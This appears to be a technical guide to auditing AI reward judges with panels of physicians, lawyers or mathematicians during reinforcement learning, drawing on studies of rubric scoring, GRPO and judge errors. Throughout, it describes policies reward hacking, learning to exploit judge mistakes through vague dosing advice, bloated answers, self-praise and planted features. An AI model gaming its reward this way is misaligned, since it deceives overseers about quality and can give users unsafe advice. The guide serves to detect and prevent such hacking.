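# How to audit AI reward judges with panels of specialists during training

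## What a reward judge does and what a specialist panel checks

A reward judge is an AI model whose scores serve as the reward in training another AI model, usually a language model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then refine it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. A short program can score arithmetic or computer code, but it can't tell whether advice about chest pain is sound. Paying physicians to score every answer isn't feasible either, since one pass through 20,000 prompts with 16 answers to each produces 320,000 answers. Developers therefore use a second AI model, the reward judge, to score them.

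A reward judge can make mistakes that only a practitioner would notice. A specialist panel is a group of qualified practitioners, such as physicians, lawyers or mathematicians, who independently grade a sample of the answers the judge grades. An audit compares the two sets of grades during training, while the developer can still stop the run or fix the judge.

### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical training loop. For each medical question, the policy wrote 16 answers, which differed because a language model picks its words partly at random. The judge, a small OpenAI model called GPT-4o-mini, scored each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A training algorithm then adjusted the policy to make higher-scoring answers more likely, and the loop repeated with new questions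 and the slightly changed policy.

The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others in its group. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, give the calculation:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \bar{R}}{\mathrm{std}(R) + \epsilon}$$

Here $R_j$ is the score of answer $j$, $\bar{R}$ is the average score in the group, $\mathrm{std}(R)$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. $A_j$ is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

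A judge that adds 0.2 to the score of every answer in a group doesn't change any answer's advantage, because the group average rises by the same 0.2. Adding 0.2 to a single answer shifts the advantage of every answer in the group. Throughout an audit, uneven score inflation therefore matters more than uniform inflation, which is close to harmless in this kind of training.

### The rubric score

The judge marks each criterion in the rubric as met or not met, and a weighted average turns the marks into a score. In the version that Gunjal and colleagues use,

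$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $c_k$ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise.

Their data set contains a question about a 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. How much sodium bicarbonate should he receive in the first four hours? Three of the seven criteria in the rubric run roughly as follows:

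- The answer works out the total requirement correctly, 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (weight 5).
- It recommends a first dose of about 150 milliequivalents (weight 5).
- It explains that a partial correction avoids the harm of correcting too fast (weight 4).

An answer that does the calculation and states the dose, but leaves out the explanation, scores (5 + 5 + 0) / 14 = 0.71.

Some rubrics also list faults, with negative weights. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula in which an answer that avoids a fault earns the absolute value of its weight. If the rubric above had a fourth criterion, "recommends the full 780 at once", with weight −3, the same answer would avoid that fault and score (5 + 5 + 0 + 3) / 17 = 0.76.

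Some judges give a single mark for the whole rubric instead of scoring each criterion separately. Gunjal and colleagues also tried this method, with marks from 1 to 10, and the policies trained that way did slightly better overall. A single mark is harder to audit, though, because when a physician disagrees with a mark of 8, auditors can't tell from that which requirement the judge misread.

Rubrics also differ in who writes them. An AI model wrote the one above from a reference answer, while physicians wrote those in HealthBench, a public set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025 and that comes up often in this field.

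### How a judge's errors become the policy's habits

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split the judge's score into three parts. In simplified notation,

$$J = Q + B + \varepsilon$$

where $Q$ is the true quality of the answer, $B$ is bias and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Bias is credit for features other than quality, such as length, flattery or an answer's praise of itself. Noise is the random slip with no pattern behind it.

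Noise favours answers that have nothing in common, so over many groups its effects on the policy largely cancel, and training is merely less efficient. Bias rewards the same feature every time, so its effects add up and lead to reward hacking, in which the judge's score rises while the quality it should measure stays flat or falls. In the terms of Wang and colleagues, the average of $B$ grows during training and the average of $Q$ does not. Repeating the training loop is enough to cause this, without any intent on the policy's part.

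Fan and Yoon give an example of this kind of error. A patient who has had a stent fitted asks how often they should have follow-up visits and whether that depends on the region. To meet one criterion, the answer must include a question about where the patient lives. The policy's answer states only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

In an invented example, the judge scores a group of eight answers to the bicarbonate question on the three criteria above. Answer 8 does the calculation, then advises tailoring the dose to the patient and monitoring closely, but never names a dose. The judge credits the dosing criterion anyway. It marks everything else correctly.

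| Answer | Criteria it really meets | Correct score | Advantage with correct scores | Judge's score | Advantage with judge's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all three | 1.00 | +1.69 | 1.00 | +1.65 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | calculation, dose | 0.71 | +0.46 | 0.71 | +0.30 |
| 5 | dose, explanation | 0.64 | +0.15 | 0.64 | −0.04 |
| 6 and 7 | calculation | 0.36 | −1.08 | 0.36 | −1.40 |
| 8 | calculation | 0.36 | −1.08 | 0.71 | +0.30 |

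With correct scores, training would discourage answer 8 as strongly as answers 6 and 7. One wrong credit doubles its score, so training reinforces it exactly as much as each of three answers that state a safe dose. The error also raises the group average from 0.61 to 0.65, which puts answer 5 just below average. The update therefore makes answer 5 slightly less likely, even though it names the right dose and explains it.

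If this was a random error, training on later groups will cancel its effect. If the judge credits cautious-sounding vagueness whenever it appears, the policy is rewarded for it across thousands of prompts and gradually learns to write that way. Mahmoud and colleagues observed that a weak judge's wrong credits made up a rising share of its new credits as training went on.

A judge's score can differ from the quality of the output for two reasons. The judge may misapply the rubric, as in the table, or it may apply the rubric faithfully when the rubric omits something important, such as a penalty for false statements. A panel can check for both problems, but it needs to ask different questions about each.

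Too much training against an imperfect score can lower real quality. Researchers had often noticed this before Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it carefully in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They optimized language models against a "proxy" reward model and scored the results with a separate "gold" model, which stood in for human graders. The gold model's score first rose and then fell as optimization increased.

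### Why the graders have to be specialists

Nobody can observe $Q$ directly, and the panel's verdict is the best available estimate of it. That estimate is of little use if the panelists cannot tell a good answer from a merely plausible one.

Medical studies provide direct evidence about lay graders. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), four physicians sorted AI-written medical answers by accuracy. Members of the public then saw a selection of these, mixed with answers by doctors, and rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers. That study used an old AI model, and results for lay readers were somewhat better in a newer survey, *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026). It asked 115 people about 15 pieces of chatbot advice and found that accuracy was the strongest predictor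 of trust. Even so, between 11% and 36% of them, depending on the case, agreed that a piece of wrong advice was accurate, with the highest figure for a headache with visual disturbance. The researchers set the accuracy labels themselves, without a clinician. Lay graders would probably catch many gross errors but miss a good share of the ones that matter most.

In law, *Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI judge with a patent attorney on 22 matched patent drafts. The judge's marks were on average 1.85 points out of 10 higher. As the GRPO formula shows, a constant surplus would not harm training. The bigger worry is how the judge ranks the drafts, because its marks had a correlation with the attorney's of 0.83 for the quality of the figures but only 0.10 for the strength of the claims, the part of a patent that defines what it protects. The low correlation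 may partly reflect drafts with nearly equal claims, since the two sets of marks for claim strength differed by only 0.32 on average, and a single attorney is a limited basis for comparison. But when an AI drafter received the same judge's feedback over four rounds of revision, the judge's own score rose from 5.43 to 6.71, and Koike-Akino and colleagues caution that this does not establish that a professional would see an improvement.

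An AI judge similarly understated differences in quality between scripts from a Polish professional exam. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), it gave 90 points to the best script and 85 to one that the examining committee considered much worse. It also missed many of the legal weaknesses the committee had commented on.

Results in law are mixed. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, the AI judge's marks fell within the spread of marks from blind human reviewers, who disagreed widely among themselves. On a stricter test of whether it could replace a single expert, the judge passed for solutions written by people but failed for those written by language models, which are the only kind a reward judge grades.

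In a mathematical proof written in ordinary prose, one false step can undermine an argument whose other steps are all valid. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that such an error can be invisible on the surface, and finding it takes someone who knows the field. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) recruited 48 graders with doctoral-level training and matched them to problems in the areas where they publish. The graders spent more than 1,000 hours on proofs by five AI models and passed 67.7% of the proofs. The highest pass rate among the AI judges was 90.2%, from Llama 4 Maverick. The AI judges date from 2025 and newer ones may be stricter, which is a reason to measure the judge in use.

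### Where a machine check replaces the panel

Gunjal and colleagues treat automatic checking as the simplest possible rubric, with one criterion, a weight of 1, and a program in place of the judge. The program may compare a final answer with the known one, or run code against a test suite, which is a set of inputs with known correct outputs. In mathematics, it can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. If the check covers everything the developer wants from the answer, a panel has nothing to add.

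That condition is easy to overlook. Faulty reasoning can produce a correct final number, and a test suite covers only the cases its authors thought of. Even with a formal proof, someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, though this is far less work than reading the proof. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) predicts that most proofs will still be graded in prose until formal tools cover the breadth of research mathematics. In the areas those tools do cover, the auditor can use the panel's time for something else.

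### Two kinds of auditor

When a developer audits a judge during a live training run, the findings only have to be valid for that run. The developer knows which judge, rubric and policy are involved, and can draw answers from the run itself. The audit has to finish in time for the developer to decide whether to continue, change the judge, or go back to an earlier version of the policy.

A benchmark builder publishes a set of prompts with a grader, usually an AI judge with rubrics, and wants to show that the grader's marks agree with those of experts. Gonzalez and colleagues did this by running seven judges on the work of five models. The builder often has more time and more graders, but cannot know how others will later use the grader. HealthBench began as a test, but Fan and Yoon, Wang and colleagues, and Gunjal and colleagues in one of their experiments trained policies on its conversations.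 Builders normally validate a grader on answers from models that never trained against it. Agreement on those answers is weak evidence about a policy that has learned over thousands of updates what the grader rewards. Builders who expect their grader to be used in training should test it for that use or state that they have not. Developers who borrow a published grader should run their own audit.

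### The stages of an audit

Both kinds of auditor follow much the same stages. The auditor first decides what claim about the judge the audit has to support, then chooses the answers for the panel to grade. These usually come from several checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved at different points in training, and they should include optimized outputs, which are answers from a policy that has already trained against the judge. The auditor then recruits the panel, whose members grade the answers without seeing the judge's scores or where each answer came from. If the experts disagree, another expert or a discussion settles the grade, which is called adjudication. The final grade is the reference label. The auditor compares the reference labels with the judge's grades to count false positives, which are answers the judge credits and the panel rejects, and false negatives, which are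 answers the judge rejects and the panel credits. A sample of ordinary answers may miss a weakness that the policy hasn't found yet, so the auditor also tries probes, which are answers built on purpose, usually with a known flaw, to test whether the judge detects it. Finally, the auditor decides what the results justify, including whether training should continue with this judge.

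## Deciding what the audit must answer

"Is the judge good?" is too vague a question for a panel, because a misleading score can come from the judge or from the rubric, and the remedies differ. A more capable judge reduces judge failure, the misapplying of criteria, but won't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. A better rubric reduces rubric failure, the omission or underweighting of something specialists care about, but is wasted on a judge that misreads it. The auditor therefore needs answers to two questions:

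- Does the judge apply the rubric as specialists would?
- Does the rubric capture what specialists value?

### Grading with the rubric and without it

Panelists check the judge by marking the same criteria on the same answers under the same instructions. In the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, the judge was instructed to accept a single example where a criterion lists several after "such as". A physician who didn't know this rule would reject many answers that give only one example, and the auditor would mistake a difference in instructions for errors by the judge.

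To check the rubric, the auditor needs experts who grade without seeing it. A rubric directs attention to its criteria, so a physician who works through them will tend to overlook whatever the rubric's writer overlooked and then agree with the judge.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, show how much a rubric can miss. They took AI-written answers to questions from three medical benchmarks and had another model insert one error into each, such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication. Twelve reviewers, five of them doctors, examined 117 of the altered HealthBench answers and judged in 80.3% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet on all three benchmarks, the original and altered answers most often received the same score. Dosage errors were among those the rubrics caught least often, although reviewers strongly agreed that they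 matter. Two other AI graders also produced mostly ties on HealthBench, which suggests that the rubrics were more at fault than any one grader. Because the errors were planted, the study doesn't measure how often a real policy makes them.

If the same expert judges the answers and writes the rubric, the order matters. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, a 2026 study of AI-written clinical notes, clinicians compared three to five notes on a case and picked the best and the worst before they wrote any criteria. An auditor can use the same order. A rubric passed only if the best note's lowest score, over repeated scoring runs, was above the worst note's highest. That test is too easy for a reward rubric, which also has to rank the answers in the middle. A clinician who has just chosen a favourite can also write criteria to fit it, so experts who had no part in writing the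 rubric are a safer choice.

Experts agree less when they grade without a rubric. In *ClinAlign* (2026), three physicians chose the better of two answers to medical questions and were unanimous in only 55.2% of cases. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.47. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) found that narrow items written for one case gave more reproducible results than several of the broad ratings. Auditing the rubric therefore takes more graders per answer than auditing the judge.

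The auditor can use both sets of verdicts to find out why a ranking is wrong. Suppose the judge scores answer A at 0.80 and answer B at 0.65, but physicians who haven't seen the rubric prefer B. The auditor recomputes both scores from the marks that other physicians gave using the rubric. If A falls to 0.60 and B stays at 0.65, the judge misapplied the rubric. If neither score changes, the judge applied the rubric correctly and the rubric is at fault.

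### Separating the two failures in a training run

In a study that Scale AI published in May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues looked for both failures in the same training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, four times, once for each combination of prompt set (medical or science) and judge (weak or strong). The medical set had 12,519 training prompts and the science set 19,806, each with its own rubric. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights.

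The reference panel consisted of three AI models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) and no humans. On answers from the untrained policy, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on about 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

To follow judge failure through training, the researchers defined an exploitation rate. Every 25 training iterations they had the policy answer 300 test prompts and looked only at newly credited criteria, those the judge marked as met now but not at the previous checkpoint. The rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel models reject:

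$$E(t) = \frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

The sums run over every criterion of every test prompt. $w$ is the criterion's weight, $N_t$ is 1 if the credit is new at checkpoint $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $J_t$ is 1 if the panel unanimously rejects it and 0 otherwise. A toy case with five criteria shows how it works:

| Criterion | Weight | Judge at previous checkpoint | Judge now | Panel models that credit it now |
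|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | not met | met | 3 |
| B | 5 | not met | met | 0 |
| C | 3 | not met | met | 1 |
| D | 2 | not met | met | 0 |
| E | 4 | met | met | 0 |

The judge newly credits criteria A to D, which have a total weight of 15. The panel unanimously rejects B and D, which have a combined weight of 7, so the exploitation rate is 7/15, or 47%. If two rejections out of three were enough, C would also count and the rate would be 67%. The whole panel also rejects E, but the calculation excludes it because the judge had already credited it. The exploitation rate therefore measures what the policy learned in the latest stretch of training and excludes errors the judge was already making.

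Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The rate climbed in much the same way in medicine when the weak judge trained policies two and four times as large. The weak judge's own score gave no reason to stop training, since it kept rising until at or near the end of the medical run. The panel's score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by the middle of training, then fell to 0.36.

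Most of the rise in the share of new credits that are wrong probably comes from the weak judge. The share can also rise without any increase in wrong credits, because correct new credits become rarer once a policy has learned the easy criteria. But this should happen under a strong judge too, and there the share stayed flat.

The researchers tested how well AI models can stand in for specialists by comparing all the models with medical experts' marks on about 3,200 criteria. They used macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel models scored between 79.7 and 80.9, the weak judge 76.3 and the strong judge 80.2. By this measure, the panel was no better than the strong judge, so a disagreement between them is weak evidence that the judge was wrong. The answers in this test also came from older GPT-4 models, not from a policy trained against a judge. An auditor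 with a human panel can use the same formula, replacing $J_t$ with the physicians' verdicts.

### How judges misread criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs into three kinds of judge failure. The examples here are invented or come from the bicarbonate question.

- Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%): the criterion requires a dose and an infusion time, and the judge accepts the dose alone.
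- Treating the implicit as explicit (34.6%): the criterion requires an explanation of why partial correction is safer, and the judge accepts a bare recommendation of partial correction.
- Imprecise matching (29.4%): the criterion requires a particular dose, and the judge accepts general advice on tailoring the dose to the patient.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. AI models sorted the errors, so a human panel might sort them differently. Even so, an auditor can use the list before grading starts by splitting compound criteria into parts. If a physician rejects "states the dose and the infusion time", the auditor can't tell which half was missing. Marking the two separately shows where the judge went wrong.

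### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

To test for rubric failure, the researchers paired the policy's answers from before and after the strong medical judge was used to train it. The three panel models judged each pair with the rubric and again without it. They preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's answer on 78.4% without it.

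Their ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show what training had changed:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics are a plausible explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. A policy can earn that kind of reward by writing more, and the average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Longer answers contain more claims, some of them false. The researchers call this only a correlation, since they didn't retrain the policy with a rebalanced rubric.

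The size of the preference also depends on the instructions the models still had when judging without the rubric. They were told to rate conciseness and pay special attention to factual errors, and warned that a long list containing several mistakes should score below a shorter, accurate answer. This advice is sensible, but it favours the untrained policy. On HealthBench prompts, where penalties carry more of the rubrics' weight, the result was much closer, with the models preferring the untrained policy on 57% of prompts, excluding ties. It is still unknown whether practising physicians would share the preference, and an auditor who asks a human panel should keep the instructions neutral about length.

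A better judge reduced the decline in quality but did not stop it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 0.95 points with the strong judge, compared with 2.26 with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 points, compared with 1.65. An audit that covered only the judge's marks would have approved the strong judge and missed the remaining decline.

### Choosing the unit of analysis

The auditor also has to decide what counts as one observation. The auditor can compare the judge with the panel on single criteria, whole answers, pairs of answers, or averages over many answers from one model. The same judge can look excellent in one of these comparisons and poor in another.

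| Unit | What it can reveal | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | where the judge misreads the rubric | anything the rubric omits |
| Whole answer | whether a single score is right | whether the judge ranks answers to the same prompt correctly |
| Pair of answers to one prompt | whether the judge prefers the answer specialists prefer | the reason for a wrong preference |
| Model average | whether the judge ranks models correctly | errors on single answers that cancel out |

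A judge can mark most criteria correctly and still make at least one error on most answers. The medical rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' study averaged about 26 criteria per prompt. With 26 criteria, a judge that marks 92% of them correctly and makes independent errors will get every mark right on only about 11% of answers.

The widest gap between units appears in IMO-Bench, a set of International Mathematical Olympiad-level tests. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built an automatic grader from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and compared it with human experts on proofs by 14 public models. Each proof earned between 0 and 7 points. The grader's and the experts' average grades for each model correlated at 0.96 on 30 basic problems and 0.93 on 30 advanced ones. Across 170 internal Google systems, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87.

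In a separate test, AI models sorted 1,000 individual proofs into four categories, from correct to incorrect. The best model, OpenAI's o3, matched the human category for only 54.0% of the proofs.

Luong and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. Averaging over 30 problems smooths out errors on individual proofs, while the single-proof test counts every error. The automatic grader also had a reference solution and grading guidelines for each problem, whereas the models in the single-proof test saw only the problem and the proof.

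Averaging can smooth out even bad grading. Suppose, for illustration, that the grader's errors on single proofs are independent, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points out of 7. Over 30 problems, the standard deviation of the average error is 2.5/√30, or about 0.46 points. The public models' true averages on the advanced problems ranged from about 0.2 to 4.6 points, so the grader would still put most of them in roughly the right order. Successive checkpoints of one policy differ far less than the public models do. The lower correlation among the internal systems, many of which are probably closely related, is therefore the better guide for a training run, though it too is based on averages.

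Averages also hide errors that follow a pattern. According to *Hyperagents* (2026), the IMO-Bench grader often puts intermediate proofs in the extreme categories, marking an almost correct proof as either correct or incorrect. Errors in opposite directions then partly cancel in a model's average score.

Later studies help to separate the effect of context from that of the unit. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on 48 solutions containing planted errors, both with and without a reference solution and marking scheme. The best judge reached a kappa of 0.53 with the human grades when it had neither. When given both, the judges in the main comparison stayed below 0.70, while two human experts reached 0.76 with each other. Context helps, but it doesn't bring the grading of single proofs up to the experts' level. An audit has to give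 the judge exactly the context it has in training, or the results won't apply to the judge as it is used there.

The 54% figure is also partly due to the four categories and older models. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* used the same 1,000 proofs but reduced the decision to pass or fail and supplied a reference solution. The best single judge agreed with the humans on 87.3% of the proofs, while a judge that failed every proof would score 65.9%. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, supplied no reference solution and reported up to 87.7%. That figure is not directly comparable with the 87.3%, because it averages a judge's accuracy on correct and on flawed proofs, so a judge that failed everything would score 50%.

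### Why training depends on the order within a group

A reward judge scores single answers rather than a model's average, and GRPO compares those scores within a group, so training depends on how the judge orders and spaces the answers to one prompt. If the judge gives the full 7 points to a worthless proof and 0 to a perfect proof of the same theorem, its average score is correct, but the update pushes the model toward the worthless proof.

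Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the difference on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots. Each prompt had four answers, and the judge was GPT-5. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but only 0.27 within prompts. Most of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts. Some prompts got good answers from every model and others got poor ones, and the judge's scores reflected this. GRPO subtracts the group average, so that part of the agreement contributes nothing to training.

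The judge also gave both answers the same score in 67% of the pairs it compared. Landesberg illustrates the effect with four answers whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same top score, choosing its favourite is the same as choosing at random, and the expected quality is about 0.74. In GRPO, a four-way tie makes every advantage zero, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Over the whole data set, choosing the judge's favourite achieved 21% of a perfect selector's improvement over random choice. Landesberg studied selection, not training, and the reference scores came with the data rather than from specialists, but the same calculation can be done with a panel's grades.

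An auditor can only do this calculation if the panel grades several answers to the same prompt. IMO-Bench makes this possible in mathematics, with about 33 graded proofs for each of its 30 advanced problems. *LeanPRM* (2026) reports that one small AI verifier accepted about 79% of those proofs, although only 30% were correct. When it had to choose among proofs of the same problem, it did little better than chance. The most useful units for auditing a reward judge are therefore the individual criterion, for finding judge failures, and the pair or group of answers to one prompt, for finding rubric failures. Model averages suit a benchmark builder who only wants to rank models.

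### What to write down before grading starts

An auditor who chooses among the many defensible units and measures after seeing the grades can nearly always find one that makes the judge look acceptable. Writing the plan beforehand prevents this. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, for example, the author fixed the main rule for combining three judges before using the validation sample. A stricter rule, under which a proof passed only if all three judges passed it, later looked better, so the author predicted that it would win on 600 unused proofs, but it only tied with the others.

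The plan starts by stating whether the question is about the judge or the rubric, and which unit goes with that question. It also has to define a pass and an error. In their main analysis, Naik and colleagues count a proof as correct only if it earns the full 7 points, while the threshold in the study of cheap judges is 6. Naik and colleagues also call an accepted flawed proof a false negative, where most auditors would call it a false positive. A plain description such as "the judge credits what the panel rejects" avoids the confusion.

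The next decision is which errors matter most. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a test on harder proofs, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 94.0% of valid proofs but only 49.0% of invalid ones. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting recognised 78.9% of valid proofs and 73.3% of invalid ones. Which is the better judge depends on how much harm each type of error does. In training, wrong credit is usually worse, because the policy can learn to produce whatever earns it. Wrong rejections also do harm if they follow a pattern. The IMO-Bench grader gave 0 points to an unconventional proof that a human expert had given 6, and a policy trained on such scores would learn to avoid unconventional proofs. In medicine, the plan should also name the criteria on which a single wrong credit could injure someone, such as doses and contraindications, because a good average could hide errors on them.

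The threshold should lie between the score a judge with no skill would get, such as the 65.9% for failing every proof, and roughly the rate at which the specialists agree with one another. Nobody can expect a judge to match the panel more closely than its members match each other. Where the threshold lies within that range depends on how much harm an error could do, and no published figure determines it.

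The last entry is the decision that each outcome triggers, including an outcome too uncertain to call. For an invented medical training run, the plan might look like this:

| | Question about the judge | Question about the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do physicians reject what the judge has newly credited? | Do physicians who haven't seen the rubric prefer the higher-scoring answer? |
| Unit | newly credited criterion | pair of answers to one prompt |
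| Most serious error | credit for a wrong dose or a missed contraindication | a higher score for the less safe answer |
| Threshold | physicians reject at most 20% of new credit by weight, and no serious errors | physicians prefer the higher-scoring answer in at least 70% of pairs |
| If the result meets it | continue training | continue training |
| If the result misses it | return to the last checkpoint that passed and replace the judge | pause training and revise the rubric |
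| If the result is unclear | grade the reserve sample before training resumes | grade the reserve sample before training resumes |

The numbers are placeholders, but the developer should agree to the real ones before anyone knows the results. A team that has already paid for three more weeks of training will find it hard to judge fairly whether 24% is close enough to 20%.

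## Choosing when to audit and which outputs to send

A training run produces hundreds of thousands of answers, and the panel can grade a few hundred of them. The policy also keeps changing, so a judge that scored last week's answers correctly may be wrong about this week's. The auditor therefore has to decide when to collect answers and which ones to send.

### Why one audit before training is not enough

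Before training starts, an auditor can test the judge only on answers from the untrained policy or from other models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, measured how well agreement on such answers predicts what happens in training. They used GPT-OSS-120B as a stand-in for human experts and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Some judges scored immediately, and others reasoned in writing first. The researchers measured each judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on 738 existing answers using Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. They then trained policies with each judge and had GPT-OSS-120B score the policies' answers.

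| Judge (size in billions of parameters) | Agreement on existing answers | GPT-OSS-120B's scores during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
| 8, reasoning learned without examples from GPT-OSS-120B | 86.0 | rose, then fell |
| 4, reasoning learned from GPT-OSS-120B | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8, reasoning learned from GPT-OSS-120B | 89.3 | kept rising |

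The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, and two judges with nearly equal agreement, 86.0 and 85.9, led to opposite results. An auditor who saw only the agreement scores could not have told which judges would fail.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain part of the reason. A test set shows how often the judge accepts a flawed answer, but a policy can only learn from flawed answers that it actually writes. They combine the two in a quantity called exposure:

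$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

A flaw produces about $Npf$ wrong rewards per training step, where $N$ is the number of answers per step, $p$ is the share of the policy's answers that have the flaw, and $f$ is the share of those that the judge accepts. If the policy writes 256 answers per step, a flaw that appears in 2% of them and is accepted 60% of the time produces about 3.1 wrong rewards per step. A flaw that is accepted 90% of the time but appears in only 0.5% of answers produces about 1.2, so the policy will probably learn the first flaw sooner.

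Lyu and colleagues trained a small policy on mathematics problems with seven different judges and tracked 14 known flaws, all of them answers with no real mathematical work. The policy learned to exploit a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure, while the judge's acceptance rate alone predicted that flaw in only 6. Accuracy was again a poor guide to which judges the policy would exploit. Of two related judges, one was 97.9% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers and the other 93.3%, but on hard problems the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one of three.

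A baseline audit can therefore help predict the first flaw to take hold, but not later ones, if the auditor measures the policy as well as the judge. In three of four follow-up runs with two planted flaws, the second flaw replaced the first 10 to 130 steps after the first had taken hold. The audit can also predict only flaws that someone thought to look for. Lyu and colleagues had to plant the flaws in the policy's earlier training because the original policy had produced them in only 19 of 174,760 answers. A panel grading a few hundred answers at baseline would almost certainly have seen none.

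### When hacking starts

Wang and colleagues studied timing with CHERRL, a test environment in which experimenters deliberately give the judge a known flaw. One AI judge scores each answer against the rubric, and a second adds 0.5 to the score if it detects a planted feature, such as self-praise. The score without the bonus serves as a clean measure of quality. The researchers dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which both the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the planted feature had passed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common onset step.

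They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy in eight settings, with four features and two sets of prompts:

| Planted preference | Onset on HealthBench | Onset on an instruction-following set |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly closing phrases | step 68 | none |
| Particular words | step 91 | step 116 |
| A particular format | none | step 301 |
| Self-praise | step 460 | step 478 |

A single audit at step 200 would have been at least 84 steps late for three of the six hacked runs and at least 101 steps early for the other three. The auditor also could not have predicted the right step from the type of bias, since the same preference for friendly closings took hold at step 68 on one set of prompts and never on the other. The researchers suspect that the policy rarely produced the favored feature in the two settings without hacking, and that longer training might have changed the result.

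Onset tended to come later when the planted feature seldom accompanied good answers early in training. A feature that often accompanies good answers becomes more common as they do, even before the policy has learned that the feature itself is rewarded. Onset also depended on the size of the bonus. With the preference for particular words on HealthBench, it moved from step 133 to step 70 as the bonus rose from 0.3 to 1.0.

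Hacking can spread quickly once it begins. In that setting with the standard bonus, the share of answers using the favoured words rose from 20% at step 93 to 60% at step 111. If a panel had taken a week to grade a sample from step 93, its grades would no longer have described the current policy.

These step numbers don't transfer to other runs. The policy was small, each run had only one planted bias, and a different learning rate would lengthen or shorten the whole timetable. In other runs too, the onset is hard to predict and the change can be abrupt, so the auditor needs frequent, lightweight checks between the panel's audits.

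### Setting the schedule

Auditors should run the first panel audit before training, on answers from the starting policy. This gives them a baseline error rate to compare all later results against, and it exposes unclear grading instructions while they are still easy to fix.

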